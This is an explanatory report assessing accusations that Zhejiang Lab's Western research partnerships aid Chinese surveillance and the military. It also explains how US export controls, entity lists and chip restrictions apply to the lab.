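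The total of 3,000 papers measures contact rather than surveillance research. It appears to include every subject, so a paper on astronomy would count as much as one on cameras. When a paper acknowledges a grant, the grant usually paid for the Western author's share of the work. The report says that Chinese laboratories rarely receive the grants directly, and that they benefit through co-authorship and shared knowledge.

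Some of the most damaging details concern only the Shanghai institute. Its director came from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state defence company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. The institute also signed contracts with two companies that the United States has sanctioned over abuses there. The foundation lists a Pentagon-funded 2022 optics paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the Shanghai institute, but The Spectator Australia lists it under Zhejiang Lab, so the paper is not reliable evidence against either.

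The clearest case involving Zhejiang Lab is a 2024 paper on multi-object tracking, written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and partly funded by the National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office. A typical tracking system finds every person or object in each video frame, predicts where each will be in the next frame, and matches new detections to old ones by position and appearance. Each object then keeps the same label as it moves, even if something briefly hides it.

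Such software can follow cars at a junction, players on a pitch or people in a crowd. The foundation's release describes the research as serving "protest monitoring and smart-city policing". This seems to be the report's judgement of how someone could use the method, and neither the release nor NTD's article quotes or names the paper. Similarly, the report stresses that AlphaTracker, one of the Shanghai institute's projects, could monitor individuals in crowds, though scientists use it to study animal behaviour. Both descriptions may be fair warnings about what the technology can do, but they are not evidence that researchers designed it for the police or that the police have used it.

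The report's British case is weaker. The foundation says the UK's research funding body gave $13 million to CAMERA 2.0, a University of Bath programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner and "focused on gait recognition", or identifying people by how they walk. CAMERA (2020) confirms the partnership, but the lab was one of 27 partners. The others included Sony, a theatre school, a hospital, British Athletics and the UK Ministry of Defence. CAMERA (2021) describes the programme as research in "intelligent interactive and visual computing", with a new motion capture studio.

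Motion capture records how a body moves and is useful in film, sport and medicine. Gait recognition would need a further step, matching a recorded walk to a known person. The two fields share methods, so the worry has some basis, but Bath's own description does not support the claim that the programme focused on identification. A place on the partner list is also not evidence that any British money or data went to Hangzhou.

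The report also links the lab to joint work with Harvard on optics and computer vision, and with Princeton on tracking. The universities did not answer questions from The Epoch Times, whose article NTD carried. Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment but published no replies. Zhejiang Lab and the University of Bath do not appear to have responded publicly either.

### What the lab gains from joint research

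Any laboratory or police force can read published papers and download many AI models. Zhejiang Lab could build GeoGPT on Llama because Meta lets people download it. A Shenzhen company needed no American research partner for its plan to use Llama to search social media for "negative sentiment" as a sign of risks to a city. China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026), a survey of recent patents, describes the plan.

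Research partners may, however, share unpublished data and code as well as the finished paper, and they learn which approaches failed. The Human Rights Foundation argues that such projects give laboratories like Zhejiang Lab access to the newest technical knowledge. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report on Pentagon-funded research by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a case at Duke University. A Chinese doctoral student there encouraged his laboratory to work with one in China, and allegedly passed on proprietary research into materials that hide objects from microwaves. Chinese state media reported mass production of such materials by 2018. The research Duke allegedly lost was unpublished, so the case is stronger evidence of this kind of transfer than a count of joint papers. No comparable evidence has come to light about Zhejiang Lab's work with Carnegie Mellon or Bath.

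Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. More than 700 academics signed a letter against a US bill that would deny federal research money to scientists with certain Chinese partners. Its organiser, the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson, said his work on quantum matter depended on Chinese expertise and had no near-term military use. According to the House committee, some Pentagon officials also believe basic research should stay open unless it is classified or subject to controls. This argument is easier to make for quantum matter than for tracking people on video, because research on video tracking can be put to use sooner.

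### Links to the police and the military

No public evidence shows a Chinese police force using technology from Zhejiang Lab. China Media Project's survey covers patents from universities, companies and a police academy for systems that would predict protests or rate individuals as risks. One patent comes from Songshan Laboratory, a state-owned institution in Henan with links to the army. The system it describes would combine social media, government records and video to track groups such as migrant workers and people on parole. The survey does not mention Zhejiang Lab, but it covers only a selection of patents, so the omission does not clear the lab. Still, the case against Zhejiang Lab lacks evidence like the Songshan patent.

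The alleged military links are hard to check. The Human Rights Foundation says the lab partners with six institutes of the People's Liberation Army, but its release does not name them. They could be anything from weapons developers to military hospitals, and the joint work could range from a shared conference to a targeting system. The report also says the lab works with CETC. That would be a serious connection, given the company's role in Xinjiang, but the published accounts do not describe their joint work.

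The lab's work with BGI on the genome model Genos is a better-documented link. The House committee lists BGI among Chinese organisations with public ties to the army. Since Genos is a public biological model, the partnership shows that the lab works with a company under suspicion, but not that the lab does military work.

An institution can do valuable and abusive research at the same time, as Stoff and Tiffert (2021) argue in *Eyes Wide Open* about the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Parts of that institute advance medicine while others work with the police. GeoGPT's usefulness to geologists therefore does not answer the critics. But Stoff and Tiffert could point to actual partnerships with public security bodies, and no one has yet published equivalent evidence about Zhejiang Lab.

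### Whether state control is enough

The critics' main argument does not depend on finding such a partnership. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* says the danger comes from the lab's "structural embedding" with defence bodies rather than from the stated aims of its projects. The report argues that Chinese laws on intelligence, national security and data oblige organisations to help the security services, so the state can take whatever a laboratory learns. It expresses less concern about espionage than about Western universities treating such laboratories as ordinary partners.

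Zhejiang Lab is a provincial foundation with national ambitions, so it can hardly claim to be independent of the state. But the legal argument applies to every university and company in China, so it gives no reason to treat this lab as worse than the others. It also establishes only what the state could demand. The publicity for the report blurred the difference between possible and actual harm. The foundation says in its release that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses, while Strategy Risks says in a statement quoted by Fox News that they "facilitated" them. The evidence about Zhejiang Lab supports the foundation's wording.

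The risk depends on what a foreign partner hands over. A geologist who downloads GeoGPT and runs it on a university computer gives the lab almost nothing, since the governance committee says it collects only basic download statistics. One who uploads an unpublished mineral survey to the hosted service has to trust the lab's promise not to keep it. Hosting the service on servers in Singapore may help, but the operator is in Hangzhou, where the authorities could pressure it. Joint work on tracking carries a different risk, because the skills a visiting researcher learns cannot be taken back afterwards or confined to civilian projects.

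## How US export controls apply to the lab

The US government can restrict what foreigners send to an institution by putting it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports of US-controlled goods need a licence. No entry for Zhejiang Lab has been found, although some accounts describe it as listed. The lab is still subject to US controls, because the main rules on AI chips apply to every organisation based in China.

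### Is the lab on a US list?

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security adds organisations to the list by publishing rules. The lab does not appear in the rules of 6 January and 12 September 2025, or in the 16 January rule that added the Beijing AI company Zhipu. The bureau made more additions in March and October 2025, and there is no sign that the lab was among them. It made no additions in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

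On 23 November 2026 the bureau blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. One was Apex, a unit of Alibaba (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba, one of the lab's founders, denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would fight the decision.

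An exporter would still have to check the current list under each of the lab's names: Zhejiang Lab, Zhijiang Laboratory and the Zhejiang Provincial Lab for Intelligent Science and Technology. The US software company Cadence paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures after selling chip-design tools to an alias of a listed Chinese military university. The bureau said Cadence had "reason to know" that the customer was an alias.

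The lab's apparent absence from the list is weak evidence in its favour. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that the bureau made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025 it made none for at least eight months, following a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* came out during this pause, in December 2025, so the bureau's inaction in the following months does not show how it judged the report's accusations.

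Three other US lists could matter to the lab. There is no known report that it is on any of them, but a foreign partner would need to check the lists directly.

- **The Military End-User List** is also the Commerce Department's. It covers parties that might put US goods to military use or pass them to someone who would. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses licences to export to them, though exporters can always apply.
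- **The Section 1260H list** names "Chinese military companies". To qualify, a company must do business such as manufacturing or commercial services and operate directly or indirectly in the United States, according to the Department of Defense (2026). A non-profit laboratory with no known US operations would be an odd fit. The list does not restrict exports, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with the companies on it. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* puts their number at 188.
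- **The Section 1286 list** names foreign institutions that the Pentagon links to "problematic activity" around research. It had 130 entries in July 2026, when the Pentagon added Fudan University, whose weather models run on one of the lab's satellites. The research firm Kharon reports that the Pentagon can no longer fund basic research involving any institution on the list.

The Section 1286 list is the most directly relevant to the lab's foreign partnerships. If the lab were on it, the US Navy could not fund more joint research like the 2024 tracking paper with Carnegie Mellon.

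### How a listing works

A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, because a significant risk of future involvement is enough.

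According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee can add a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A single department can therefore keep an institution on the list. The law does not require the bureau to warn a party or invite public comment before listing it, and the published reasons are often only a sentence or two.

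Once a party is listed, anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by the US export regulations usually needs a licence, even for items that would not otherwise require one. Most Chinese entries carry a presumption of denial, so the bureau will normally refuse. The requirement also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese company could not freely pass US equipment it already owned to a listed party.

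The regulations also cover some goods made outside the United States. In June 2026 the bureau fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for supplying sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without US licences. Bosch had made them in Germany, but with equipment that depended on US technology.

The regulations generally do not cover openly published research. A listing would therefore not automatically stop an American from writing a paper with Zhejiang Lab, but it could stop them from sending the lab an instrument or unpublished technical details that the regulations cover.

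### Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Beijing Academy

The closest parallel to Zhejiang Lab is Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the bureau listed on 6 January 2025. Its entry gives "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology" as another name. The bureau listed Ji Hua Laboratory in Foshan, also a provincial laboratory, in the same rule, so provincial status does not prevent a laboratory from being listed.

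The bureau gave the same reasons for both laboratories and five other Chinese institutions and companies. It said they had acquired, or tried to acquire, US items to support China's military modernisation. It also said they had "demonstrable ties to activities of concern", including work on hypersonic weapons, software to model weapons and the damage they do, and support for "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. The bureau did not say which of these activities it attributed to Peng Cheng or to any of the other six.

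Little of this fits what is publicly known about Zhejiang Lab. It reportedly owned US chips, but there is no public evidence that it bought them for the military or worked on hypersonic weapons. Involvement in military-civil fusion would be easier to allege, because the Pentagon's description of the policy, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), extends to universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities". The lab's alleged military links might be enough if someone documented them.

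The reason for listing Zhipu would fit the lab more easily. On 16 January 2025 the committee listed ten companies in the Zhipu group because they advanced China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", according to the Federal Register (2025). Zhejiang Lab also develops advanced AI, so the case for listing it would depend on whether its work helped the military. The Zhipu notice gives no details on that point, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence has to be.

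The bureau added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list in March 2025, and the academy protested. The bureau announced the decision, along with many other additions, in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities* counts 53 Chinese names among the 82 added that month. One aim of the additions was to limit China's ability to acquire and develop high-performance computing for military use.

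The academy's case shows that research institutes can be targets as well as weapons makers and chip companies. Zhejiang Lab works in the same field as the academy and has its own large AI cluster. But working in the same field is not one of the "specific and articulable facts" that the committee needs. The public evidence about Zhejiang Lab would make a weak case, though the committee may also have unpublished information.

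### Controls on chips for all of China

Nvidia's A100 shows how the controls on chips work. The US rules score a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the A100's ordinary 16-bit speed, the score is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send China chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met these criteria. Nvidia launched the chip in 2020, so the lab could have bought its reported stock before the controls began. Owning these chips is therefore not evidence that the lab broke or evaded US rules.

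In January 2026 the bureau relaxed the rules for certain chips, replacing the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review if exporters meet conditions on security, testing and production. The A100 is now an old design and may well qualify. Reviewers can consider the buyer, so the lab's alleged military links could count against it even if it is not listed. A listing would probably make the purchase harder still by restoring the presumption of denial.

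Until recently, a Chinese organisation that could not import advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing to an organisation based in China. A data centre that already does so has 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

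GeoGPT, the lab's only known service abroad, runs on servers in Singapore. The new rule also requires a licence for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, whoever the customer is, although US-owned companies can avoid this requirement. It is unclear what chips GeoGPT uses, and answering geologists' questions may take too little computing to count as significant. Training a large model abroad would be much more likely to require a data centre with a licence.

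### Listed partners and the affiliates rule

Working with a listed organisation does not put a partner on the list. In April 2021 the United States listed seven Chinese supercomputing bodies, including the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, which shared that year's Gordon Bell Prize with the lab. The Record's *US adds seven Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist* reports that the official reason was help for the Chinese military. US rules did not forbid the lab to run a simulation on the centre's Chinese-made machine, but they would restrict it from giving the centre US chips or buying them on the centre's behalf.

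The same limits apply to the lab's work with BGI, its partner on the genome model Genos, if the BGI institute involved is listed. In March 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added 28 Chinese entries to the list, reportedly including units of BGI. The exact unit matters because a listing has traditionally covered only the organisation it names, not other companies in the same group.

In September 2025 the bureau tried to change this with its "affiliates rule", which would extend the restrictions to any foreign organisation in which listed parties together own at least 50 per cent, directly or through other companies. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that it would cover 20,000 more companies in China alone. The bureau suspended the rule that November for a year as part of the trade truce. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended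 the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Even if the rule returns in January, it is unlikely to reach the lab. The rule extends restrictions from listed owners to the companies they own, and none of the lab's three founders appears to be on the Entity List. Alibaba is on the Section 1260H list, but that list does not trigger the rule. Apex is listed, but it is not known to own any part of the lab. The rule would matter more if the United States listed the lab itself, since it would then cover any company in which the lab held at least half the shares.

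### The arguments for and against the controls

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, justified the 2021 supercomputer listings when she announced them by arguing that many modern weapons, perhaps almost all, depend on supercomputing. Her examples, according to ExecutiveGov, were nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The bureau made a similar argument about AI in its 2026 rule on remote access, saying that advanced models could help an adversary design weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation.

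This argument applies to Zhejiang Lab even if all its current projects are harmless. A cluster that trains a genome model this month can train something else the next, and an American exporter has no practical way to check. But it is a better argument for controlling powerful chips than for listing a particular laboratory, because it applies to every Chinese owner of a large cluster.

China's government objects that the United States uses its lists to hold back Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon added Alibaba and others to the Section 1260H list in June 2026, the commerce ministry called the additions wrongful and barred exports of dual-use goods to ten US organisations. Tao and Qi's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an unnamed expert who called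 the US listings groundless and accused Washington of using sanctions as a weapon.

Some evidence supports the charge that politics affects the lists. The bureau stopped adding names after the trade truce, though the military uses of computing had not changed. In January 2025 it removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to encourage cooperation with India, while noting that India has nuclear weapons. But the Entity List is openly meant to serve foreign policy as well as national security, so a political motive does not make a listing groundless. China also cited national security to justify its own restrictions on US companies. Outsiders can rarely judge whether a particular listing is groundless, because the bureau seldom publishes its evidence in enough detail.
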